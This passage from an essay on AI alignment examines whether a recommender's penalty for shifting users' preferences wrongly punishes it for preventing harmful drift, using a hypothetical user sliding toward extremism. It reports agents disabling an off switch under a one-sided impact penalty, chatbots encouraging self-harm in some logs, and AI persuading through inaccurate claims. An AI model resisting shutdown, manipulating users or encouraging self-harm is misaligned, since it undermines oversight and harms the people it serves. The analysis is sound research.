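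In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off didn't change them back. This suggests that it is easier to keep Irene from following extremist accounts than to undo the effects afterwards. That makes the problem of timing worse, because the best time to help her is early, when the platform has the least evidence that she needs help.

### Changing what the feed shows

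A platform could change the feed for everyone instead of singling out individuals. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach across several platforms. It used a browser extension to test alternative feeds on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the 2024 American election. Participants were randomly assigned to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, a second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value.

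Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change offset about two and a half years of the national trend.

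This effect is real but small, and it may not carry over to extremism. The same study found no effect on participants' support for partisan violence, which is closer to what a designer would worry about in Irene's case. It also found no effect on empathy or well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because their extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

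An earlier experiment on X found a similar effect in much less time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked the feeds of American users for seven days, after three days without changes. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed made participants feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than those with an unmodified feed, and adding more of these posts made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. The same tool can therefore slow a drift or speed it up.

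In both studies, the comparison group used the platform's own algorithm. If that algorithm was making people more hostile, the new ranking may only have removed some of that added hostility, without slowing any natural drift. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, whether users switched it on or off. If the algorithm wasn't adding hostility, a ranking that led to less hostility than the algorithm probably also led to less than a chronological feed would have. This evidence is weak because the experiments took place a year apart with different people, but it is the closest these studies come to showing prevention.

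Shorter experiments have found smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated recommendations on a copy of YouTube's interface in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The recommendations had little effect on participants' political views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments could not test for a slide like Irene's, which takes a year.

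Users can also resist a change of feed. People given Kalra's random feed saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts but became 18 per cent more likely to share the ones they did see. The users most interested in such posts looked for them elsewhere on the platform or left for other platforms. Similarly, if Irene's feed suddenly lost her brother's posts, she could go to his profile. Kalra's survey found no difference in political attitudes and was large enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

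A recommender can still affect what people look for outside its feed. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a recommender that never shows harmful content. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or finds something on her own, and only in the second case can she come across harmful content. The chance that she does is

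P(harm) = (1 − P(accepts a recommendation)) × (harmful share of what she would choose on her own).

Suppose Irene accepts 80 per cent of recommendations, and 10 per cent of what she chooses on her own is extremist content. The chance that she rejects a recommendation and chooses extremist content instead is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Now suppose the recommender can raise her acceptance to 90 per cent by showing her angry but permissible political posts. A designer who assumes that her tastes are fixed will expect the chance to fall to 1 per cent. But if the angry posts gradually raise the extremist share of her own choices to 40 per cent, the chance will rise to 4 per cent.

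Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes are fixed, the best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to accept, with or without a penalty for harm. If tastes can change, the penalty affects the best policy, and the recommender has to predict how its recommendations will change those tastes. In a simulation based on film ratings, policies that did this performed up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. So a recommender that is good at preventing drift needs a model of how to influence what people want, as does a manipulative one.

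Slowing drift doesn't always reduce engagement. Kalra's random feed reduced it substantially, but Stray and colleagues found that time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change. In an experiment at Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues showed people less potentially objectionable video and increased engagement by up to 2 per cent. Platforms therefore lose less engagement by preventing drift than the example of the extremist who clicks reliably suggests, although gains this small would offset only a light drift penalty.

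### Talking people out of beliefs

The largest changes come from conversations. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated a procedure they had introduced in 2024 and examined its components. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. A language model summarized the belief, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the belief in a live text conversation, after which participants rated their confidence again.

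In the second of the two new experiments, with 903 American adults, average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. In a control group that talked to an AI about something unrelated, belief fell by 1.4 points. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. Most believers still believed the theory, but less firmly. A single written message, with no conversation, reduced belief by 11.8 points.

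The first experiment, with 1,290 participants, tested which parts of the procedure mattered. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. It was 11.6 points when they told the model to inform rather than persuade, and 9.1 points when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Neither of these two results differed detectably from the standard version, although the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. An AI may therefore be able to reduce false beliefs openly and with evidence, which is easier to defend than quietly rearranging someone's feed.

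Irene's brother shares the beliefs she is picking up, so it matters whether the conversation works when people close to the believer agree with the theory. In the second experiment, participants reported how many of the people close to them agreed. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did.

But the participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs with an AI for a study, and the researchers measured the change immediately afterwards. They also measured beliefs rather than preferences, so a conversation like this might not help Irene much if she reads extremist posts because she enjoys feeling part of her brother's group.

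The effects of such conversations can fade a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, even after debaters had trained against the AI that had beaten them.

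The researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In a fourth experiment, an AI raised much more money for charity than the canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

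These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so it is impressive that any effect remained after most of a year. But Irene's brother posts every day, so an AI would probably have to keep talking to her about politics to slow her drift. Such repeated influence on someone's opinions is close to what the drift penalty is supposed to discourage.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. An AI could therefore talk Irene out of one set of false beliefs by giving her another. It could also push her further into the false beliefs she already has, since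 Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

### What the trials compared

A trial shows prevention only if harmful drift would have been greater without the intervention, so the comparison group matters as much as the size of the effect.

| Study | Compared with | Time until last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
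| Kalra | Personalized feed | 1 month for viewing | 27% fewer toxic posts seen, attitudes unchanged |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | X's usual feed | 10 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Platforms' usual feeds | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | The same people before the conversation | Same session | Belief down 10.9 points |
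| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Unrelated AI conversation | Same session | Belief down 13.1 points more, after adjustment |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political attitudes | Unrelated AI conversation | 5 to 10 months | Effect of 12.9 points, later 1.9 |

Only the first experiment by Costello and colleagues relies on comparing the same people before and after. Some of its 10.9-point change could have come from people rating an extreme belief less extremely the second time, but the control group in their second experiment suggests that this accounts for only a point or two.

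The two studies whose control groups talked with an AI about an unrelated topic come closest to comparing an AI's influence with natural drift. But participants went back to feeds that other AI systems had arranged, so the comparison isolates the influence of one AI system, not of AI in general. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, natural drift also had no time to happen, so the control group shows only what people would have believed at the end of the session, not a year later.

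None of these trials enrolled people at the start of a harmful drift and followed them to see whether it slowed. One reason is that such people are rare. If one user in 1,000 is heading for extremism, the study by Stray and colleagues would have included about nine of them, divided among six groups. A trial with 1,000 such people in each group would need a million users per group, half the number Kalra assigned to the random feed. Enrolling only users flagged by the detector described above would reduce this to about 57,000 per group. Either way, the researchers would need a platform's cooperation, and they would have to let people in the control group drift without intervening.

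## Penalizing prevention

A designer might leave the drift penalty as it is, because a platform would often misjudge who is drifting towards harm. A recommender that slowed Irene's drift would still lose score, and the designer would accept this as a downside of stopping manipulation.

### What happens and what should happen

One defence of the penalty starts from the purpose of a baseline. In the comments on a 2020 post that Krakovna published as Vika, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline. Inaction can lead to the right outcome or to a pedestrian's death. He suggested penalizing an agent for changing a good baseline and expecting it to depart from a bad one.

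Krakovna replied that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen, so that designers can filter out effects the agent did not cause. To specify what should happen, people usually have to judge each environment separately, and impact measures are meant to avoid that. Alex Turner, who also works on impact measures, asked Shimi how anyone would know what should happen.

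Shimi answered that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna thought this came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility. She compared the inaction baseline to a world where nobody ever deployed the agent. If a person dies in that world, the agent isn't responsible, so the death is not part of its impact. By the same reasoning, Irene's turn to extremism is not part of the recommender's impact, because her brother would have drawn her into it anyway.

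That is a good reason not to penalize the recommender for the slide, but it doesn't show that prevention should be penalized. The recommender causes both prevention and amplification, so the filter lets both through. Whether they should receive the same penalty depends on the deviation measure. When Stuart Armstrong objected that a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine, Krakovna said that the deviation measure should distinguish them, since a death removes more options. She later conceded that impact measures probably need some information about what things mean to people. Telling Irene's rescue from her radicalization requires that information.

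### Bystanders and doctors

Philosophers have used a test much like Krakovna's to separate doing harm from allowing it: an agent does harm only if the harm would not have happened if the agent had been absent or had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports several counterexamples. In one, from Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer, Franz, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz only allowed the death, although he plainly killed the man.

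A platform could make Franz's excuse. Suppose its recommender radicalizes Irene, who would otherwise have joined a rival platform and been radicalized just as much by that platform's recommender. Compared with a world in which the first recommender was never deployed, that recommender has had no impact on her. The natural-drift baseline avoids this result only if the designer removes every AI system from the comparison world, not just the one being trained.

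Jonathan Bennett's objection bears more directly on prevention. He thought that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". Your choice not to stop something bad when you could is open to criticism, but the same event in a world without you would reflect nothing about your conduct.

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, even on someone who could have prevented the harm. But Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five exceptions. A person may have to help if he injured the victim negligently, injured her innocently, has a special relationship with her, has undertaken to rescue her, or is subject to a statute that requires it. Irene's relationship with a recommender that chooses what she reads every day is closer than one between strangers, and her relationship with a chatbot she confides in is closer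 still.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show how such a relationship can change the baseline. They measure harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off she would have been under a default action. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients, and a treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others. For a bystander, the default is to give no treatment, so he does no harm by walking on, though he may still deserve blame. For a doctor whose guidelines require the treatment, the default is to give it. If she withholds it, she harms the 30 per cent of patients who die without it but would have been cured with it.

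A never-deployed baseline treats every AI system as a bystander, which is a poor description of one that is already advising the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 69 messages in which people told chatbots about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. If these people would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, only the encouragement counts as impact. Yet most people would also object to a chatbot doing neither, which happened in at least a third of cases.

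Someone can be responsible for harm they didn't cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for a child's behaviour. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) puts the duty of care on developers, who should design systems that don't expose users to unreasonable risks of harm.

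The comparison with a doctor works best where there is an accepted standard of care, as there is for suicidal patients. There are no guidelines for how a recommender should treat a user whose politics are changing. As an alternative, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of a default action, but somebody would still have to set that level for Irene. Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to save the soldier, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition counts the officer's decision as harmful even though he could not have saved the soldier.

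Even if allowing harm is less serious than doing it, that would at most excuse a recommender for failing to prevent harmful preference drift. It would not justify penalizing a recommender that prevents it, just as excusing a bystander who doesn't rescue a drowning swimmer would not justify fining one who does.

The excuse is also weaker for a machine. Some philosophers defend people's freedom not to help by arguing that their bodies and belongings would otherwise not really be their own. A recommender has no life of its own that helping Irene could intrude on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm argues that arguments based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experience, while those based on the victim's moral status may apply just as well. *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) also argues that differences between driverless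 cars and human drivers affect how the distinction applies.

### Refusing to rank preferences

Another possible reason to keep the penalty is that any exception for prevention requires somebody to decide which preferences are worse than others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls writing down the desirable preferences an "unenviable task". There may be no defensible ranking, or it may be wrong to build one into a system that influences people's politics. Even if a good ranking exists, the designers may not be the right people to describe it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define human flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. If Irene's platform decides alone, a few employees will be judging the opinions of millions of people.

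But if a designer refuses to rank preferences, Irene's will keep drifting, and her brother is willing to rank her opinions. The penalty also implies a ranking, since it places the natural course above every alternative.

If the aim is neutrality, a path-specific objective fits better because it neither rewards nor penalizes the system for changing preferences. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when they are exposed to many different influences. But Irene's influences come mostly from one direction, and a system that isn't trying to change her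 politics could still leave her feed full of her brother's posts, which might be enough to radicalize her.

An exception for prevention also requires only a judgment that a particular drift is bad, not a complete ranking of preferences. Developers already make such judgments. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, lists excessive neutrality among the risks to guard against. In one of its scenarios, a user who is being threatened calls it a private matter, and the chatbot stays neutral despite the danger.

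Few people would defend the chatbot's neutrality there. The objection to ranking is stronger in politics, where people disagree about what counts as extremism. It therefore supports having a short list of harmful drifts rather than none, and that list would include addiction and suicidal thoughts but leave out most political opinions.

### When rescue becomes steering

To slow Irene's slide, a platform would have to be allowed to influence her politics, and it could abuse that permission. For example, it could demote posts from a party whose tax policy it dislikes and say that it was protecting users from extremism.

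Public scrutiny might not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum on nudges. Respondents on the left mostly supported a nudge when the example served a liberal agenda and opposed it when the example served a conservative one. Respondents on the right did the opposite. If people judge influence by its results, many will accept manipulation as rescue when they like the results.

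The literature on paternalism offers a way to narrow the permission. Paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist will stop him if that is the only way to find out whether he knows about the damage, but will let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist may stop him even then.

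A related distinction is between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A weak paternalist will restrain someone who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground. Only a strong paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's values, will restrain someone who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

If Irene is hostile to some group because she believes invented crime figures, a recommender that shows her the real ones corrects her ignorance. A betting site that delays a compulsive gambler's deposit until the next morning counteracts compulsion. Neither intervention overrides a settled choice. But if Irene knows the facts, has thought about them for years and is still an extremist, only a strong paternalist would accept a recommender that covertly tries to change her opinions.

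In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks instead whether a person is mistaken by the standards of her own point of view, which includes her ideal self, or only by outside standards. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) similarly ties permissible interference to a person's considered life plan, but cautions that this doesn't mean AI systems should be designed to be paternalistic. Irene's standards shift with her politics, so this justification for intervening is likely to weaken as she drifts, even though the harm is growing.

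How the AI prevents drift also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that a nudge limits autonomy if learning about it would lead the person to reject it, so that it stopped working. A notice telling Irene that most of her feed now comes from six extremist accounts passes this test because it works only if she reads it, while secretly hiding her brother's posts probably fails. Open methods may not be much less effective, since Costello and colleagues detected no loss of effect when their AI informed people instead of trying to persuade them.

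A designer can't avoid the problem by building a recommender that influences nobody, because any order of posts makes some choices more likely. Similarly, a cafeteria manager who arranges the food at random still affects what people eat.

The danger of abuse therefore justifies limits on when and how a recommender intervenes. A drift penalty is a crude substitute for such limits, because the notice and the hidden posts receive the same penalty if they change Irene's preferences by the same amount. An advantage of the penalty is that the designer doesn't have to trust the platform's account of whom it is rescuing, or from what. If nobody outside the platform can check that account, keeping the penalty may be better.

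### Mistaken rescues and missed ones

The two possible mistakes about prevention also have different effects. If the penalty stops the recommender from preventing harmful drift in Irene's preferences, she ends up where she would have been anyway, whereas a recommender that intervenes when someone was in no danger changes that person's preferences for no reason.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a second treatment for the disease described above, which cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. The first treatment cures 60 per cent, and half of the remaining 40 per cent recover on their own, so 80 per cent survive with either treatment. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10 per cent of patients, while the first harms none, and doctors prefer the first.

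In their definition, the harm of an action is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, or zero if she would not have been. Benefit is defined in the opposite way, and the expected gain from an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A designer who thinks harm is worse than a missed benefit can subtract the harm again with an extra weight κ, which makes the objective

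expected benefit − (1 + κ) × expected harm.

This objective discourages mistaken rescues without penalizing successful ones. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to an investor's return. A harm-averse assistant has no reason to avoid the trade. But if the assistant were penalized for any departure from what the investor would otherwise have earned, gaining her an extra $10 would lower its score just as losing her $10 would. The drift penalty likewise penalizes successful prevention, so the asymmetry between errors is an argument for a different penalty.

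Suppose a rescue does a user B of good if she was heading for harm and H of damage if she wasn't, and p is the probability that she was. The harm-averse objective favours the rescue if

pB > (1 + κ)(1 − p)H.

If only 2 per cent of flags are correct, as in the earlier example of extremism, B must be more than 49(1 + κ) times H. If 27 per cent are correct, as in the gambling example, B must be more than 2.7(1 + κ) times H. A reminder of how much a gambler has lost could easily meet the gambling threshold. A long campaign to change a user's politics probably could not meet the one for extremism.

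The platform would struggle to measure the harm, however, because trials compare groups. If a new feed lowers average interest in extreme content, it may have helped some users and harmed nobody, or helped many and driven a few further into extremism. To distinguish these cases, the platform needs a model of how the feed affects individuals. The researchers fitted such a model for the drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent. Gentler prevention might offer a similar trade-off, though a drug trial can't establish that.

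The asymmetry fails when missed rescues are much worse than mistaken ones. A contented gambler can dismiss an unnecessary warning in a few seconds. A gambler who needed the warning and never got it may lose his house and still be unable to stop. He ends up where he would have been anyway, but he can't get back from there. Irreversible addiction also weakens the objection from autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the argument that keeping people from mind-destroying drugs now preserves their ability to choose later.

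Irene's slide is somewhere in between. People do leave extremist movements, but the experiment on X suggested that a feed's effects can outlast the feed.

### Help on request

The mildest version of this position keeps the penalty on prevention but lets a user ask for help. It follows from a suggestion in Vika's post that the penalty should apply to all impact, and that the task reward should make up for the impact the task requires. If Irene asks the platform to keep her away from extremist content, doing so becomes part of the recommender's task.

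Suppose the designer responds to her request by adding a reward q for keeping her interest at or below 0.3. If the penalty weight λ is just high enough to deter amplification, holding her interest at 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.4λ, slightly more than twice what amplification would earn in extra engagement. If prevention brings no extra engagement, the recommender will hold her interest there as long as q exceeds this penalty. For users who haven't asked, q is zero, and the recommender doesn't alter their drift.

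The penalty also keeps the help from going further than Irene asked. Lowering her interest to 0.1 would increase the penalty from 0.4λ to 0.6λ without earning any more reward.

This version removes much of the worry about paternalism, because Irene has asked for the help. The designer doesn't have to rank her preferences either, since she has said which one she wants to resist. But a platform that accepts her request has begun something like a rescue and should not stop halfway, so the reward would have to continue for as long as the request stands. If Irene withdraws the request after she has begun to change, the designer must decide whether it still counts. The same question arises if advance consent exempts prevention from the penalty altogether.

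People who never ask for help would be left out. A gambler who bans himself from a betting site would get help, but one who believes his next bet will win back his losses would not. Neither would someone too ashamed to ask, or a child who doesn't know anything is wrong. Irene would probably be left out too, because by the time she notices the change she is glad of it. Her mother might notice and ask on her behalf, but that would not be Irene's request.

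It can also be unclear whether someone has asked for help. One person in the chat logs wrote, "I don't want to be here anymore", which shows a need for help but doesn't ask for it. In another scenario from *Apertus*, a user says that he intends to harm himself, then refuses offers of help, treating the matter as private. If the chatbot had to wait for a request, it would earn no reward for trying to change either person's mind, and would be penalized if it succeeded.

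## Exempting prevention

If the designer exempted prevention from the drift penalty, a chatbot could talk a user out of harming himself without being penalized, and the penalty would still discourage it from making him worse. An exemption is weaker than a reward because it removes the penalty for helping without adding an incentive to help. Someone also has to decide how to distinguish prevention from other ways of moving a user off his natural course.

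### Penalizing one direction only

The simplest change is to keep natural drift as the baseline and penalize departures from it only in the harmful direction. The penalty in Irene's case becomes the amount by which her interest in extreme content exceeds its natural level, or zero if it doesn't. In the five-step example, her interest naturally reaches 0.7. A recommender that holds it to 0.3 now receives no penalty, while one that raises it to 0.9 is still penalized 0.2.

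This one-sided penalty also removes the difficulty with the weight λ. A λ above 5g still deters amplification that would increase engagement by g, but it no longer penalizes prevention. The recommender will prevent Irene's slide if she would engage even slightly more as a moderate than after sliding. If she would engage less as a moderate, it will let her slide, because nothing in the objective offsets the lost clicks.

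Someone has to decide, though, that a rise in a preference is harmful. If the designer applied the same formula to Irene's interest in gardening, the recommender could suppress her new hobby without penalty but would be penalized for encouraging it. So the designer needs to label the harmful direction of each preference, and should keep the ordinary two-sided penalty for any preference without a label.

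One can avoid the label by setting the penalty to zero for any outcome between the user's starting point and her natural course. Irene's interest could then end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 without a penalty, while amplification to 0.9 would still incur a penalty of 0.2. But the recommender would also incur no penalty for stopping her from taking up gardening, or for keeping a therapy user in the unhealthy thoughts he was about to question.

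A label also doesn't specify how far the recommender should lower a person's interest. Under the one-sided penalty, the recommender could push Irene's interest from 0.2 down to 0, perhaps by hiding a lawful protest movement that its classifier confuses with an extremist one. The designer can limit this by penalizing any fall below her starting value, so that pushing her to 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1. That limit would be wrong for someone who was already an extremist when the recommender took over, because it would penalize any reduction in his interest.

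### Counting lost options instead

Research on side effects offers a possible way to find the harmful direction without asking anybody. Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability as

(1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(a; s), 0)

where a is the actual state, b is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of possible states s. R(x; s) measures how easily one can get from x to s. It is 1 if x and s are the same state, and each step needed to get there multiplies it by a discount factor. The formula truncates each difference at zero, so it counts only states that have become harder to reach. Attainable utility, in its original form, takes the absolute difference instead, so it penalizes new options as heavily as lost ones.

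Both measures concern what the agent can reach, but a designer could measure the user's options instead. Suppose a person either smokes or doesn't, starting takes one month, quitting takes 24 months, and the discount factor is 0.9 per month. A non-smoker's access to smoking is then 0.9, and a smoker's access to not smoking is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08. The resulting penalties are as follows.

| What the AI system does | One-sided penalty | Absolute penalty |
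|---|---|---|
| Keeps someone from becoming a smoker | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Turns a non-smoker into a smoker | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The absolute version penalizes causing a smoking addiction and preventing one equally. The one-sided version penalizes causing the addiction about nine times as heavily as preventing it, even though nobody has labelled smoking as bad. The difference arises because quitting is harder than starting.

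Radicalization is less lopsided. If joining an extremist movement and leaving it each take a year, the one-sided penalty is 0.36 whether the AI radicalizes Irene or keeps her moderate. If leaving takes two years, and it may well take longer than joining, the penalty for radicalizing her rises to 0.46, but the penalty for prevention is still 0.36. As an extremist she would lose moderate friends and perhaps her job, while as a moderate she misses out on her brother's circle and any standing she might have gained there. The formula truncates each difference separately, so keeping her friends doesn't offset missing out on the movement.

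If the penalty counted only whether she could ever get from one state to the other, the AI could prevent the drift without penalty, but it could also radicalize her without penalty as long as she could still leave.

Some welcome changes also close off options. For example, a woman may gradually come to want children. Having them would leave her fewer ways to spend her thirties, and she couldn't undo the decision. An AI penalized only for lost options could talk her out of having children and incur almost no penalty.

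Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. A designer could then give weight to Irene's moderate friendships and none to her place in the movement. That would exempt prevention from the penalty, but only because somebody had judged which of her options are worth keeping.

Ignoring gains also has a drawback. In another of their tests, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the initial inaction baseline, the agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any difference left it alone. This is probably because an agent that can't be turned off has more options, and the one-sided penalty ignores the increase. For a recommender, the nearest thing to an off switch is the user's ability to delete the app. Making the app hard to delete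 takes an option away from the user, which is a reason to count her options and not the system's.

Lindner and colleagues agree that a deviation measure should distinguish good effects from bad ones. In their example, an agent discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its other work, with no downside. The agent should use it, but an ordinary impact penalty discourages it from doing so. They consider specifying which effects are good an open problem, because the specification can be wrong in the same way as any other reward.

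They also suggest treating a large deviation as a signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of penalizing it directly. A recommender about to move many users away from extremism would then need the designer's feedback first. The designer would still have to judge the direction of the shift, but could do so for a particular case, after seeing the posts and the expected effects. This approach would work for a policy that affects a million users, but no designer could review every user's feed.

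### A baseline better than natural drift

A designer could instead keep the two-sided penalty but measure the recommender's effect against a better baseline than natural drift. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method allows this, because it accepts as a baseline any course of preferences that the designer trusts, or a family of them. For Irene, the baseline could be how her preferences would change on the conscientious editor's feed described earlier.

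Suppose the editor's feed would leave her interest in extreme content at 0.3. A recommender that holds her at 0.3 has a distance of 0 from this baseline, one that does nothing and lets her drift to 0.7 has a distance of 0.4, and one that takes her to 0.9 has a distance of 0.6. This baseline does more than exempt prevention from the penalty, because it also penalizes the recommender for letting her drift.

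A better baseline also exposes harms that a bad one hides. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is no loss compared with a crash. Natural drift can hide harms in the same way. If Irene would have come to believe invented crime figures anyway, a recommender that shows them to her has not moved her off her natural course, but it has moved her away from where the editor's feed would have led her.

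For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the agent follows the road, though they say such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. For Irene, people would also disagree about what the baseline policy should be. Another good editor might leave her at 0.5, and a partisan one might leave most of his readers devoted to one party. If the designer used the partisan editor's policy as the baseline, the penalty would encourage the recommender to make Irene devoted to that party too.

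The editor's feed also reflects his tastes on everything besides extremism. Suppose Irene's interest in gardening would naturally reach 0.6 but would stay at 0.1 on the editor's feed, because he never covers gardening. A recommender that leaves her hobby alone then incurs a penalty of 0.5. The designer could use the editor's feed as the baseline for extremism and natural drift for everything else, but would then have to list the preferences on which to follow the editor. A one-sided penalty requires the same list but only a direction for each preference, whereas the editor has to supply a level for each one at every step.

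The designer could also trust both courses. Carroll and colleagues use the expected distance when there are several trusted courses. If Irene's natural drift and the editor's feed get equal weight, the penalty is 0.2 for doing nothing, 0.2 for holding her at 0.3, and 0.4 for amplification. This is close to a pure exemption, since prevention and inaction receive the same penalty. But the recommender could also push her interest in gardening anywhere between 0.6 and 0.1 without increasing its penalty.

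A baseline built from the preferences of an informed user, such as an idealized one who has read everything, would still need an editor in practice. The designer would have to simulate her, and so decide which sources she believes and what counts as a fact. If an informed Irene would still become an extremist because of her values, the baseline would again include that change, and the AI would again be penalized for preventing it.

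The editor's feed has one practical advantage over both the informed user and natural drift, because a platform can run it. The platform could assign some users to the feed at random and observe how their preferences change, and outsiders could read the feed and object to it. This wouldn't show how Irene in particular would have changed, but nobody can observe even this much about a world without recommenders.

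### Taking away the motive

The drift penalty discourages all changes to preferences because some recommenders would change them for gain. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues try to remove that gain. Their method has no penalty, so it needs no exemption for preventing harmful drift.

They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Preferences are hard to write a reward for because, as described earlier, nobody may be fit to rank them. Other examples are market prices, since the law may forbid a trading system to aim for a particular one, and the political effects of a ruling, which a judge may have to disregard when applying a statute.

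The method is safe only where the delicate part is also stable against actions that aren't aimed at it, though it need not resist deliberate attacks. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. If a program makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, they are unlikely to delete them by accident, but an intruder can type the words just as easily.

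An agent has a control incentive over some part of the world if it can get more reward by changing that part. In a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action to that part and on to the reward. A recommendation can lead to clicks by two routes. Irene may click on a post because she already likes that kind of post, or the post may change what she likes and so lead to clicks later. A path-specific objective counts only the effect on reward that comes through the first route.

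The designer scores each action as though Irene's later preferences would be the same whatever the recommender did. Her real preferences may still change, but the recommender can't raise its score by changing them.

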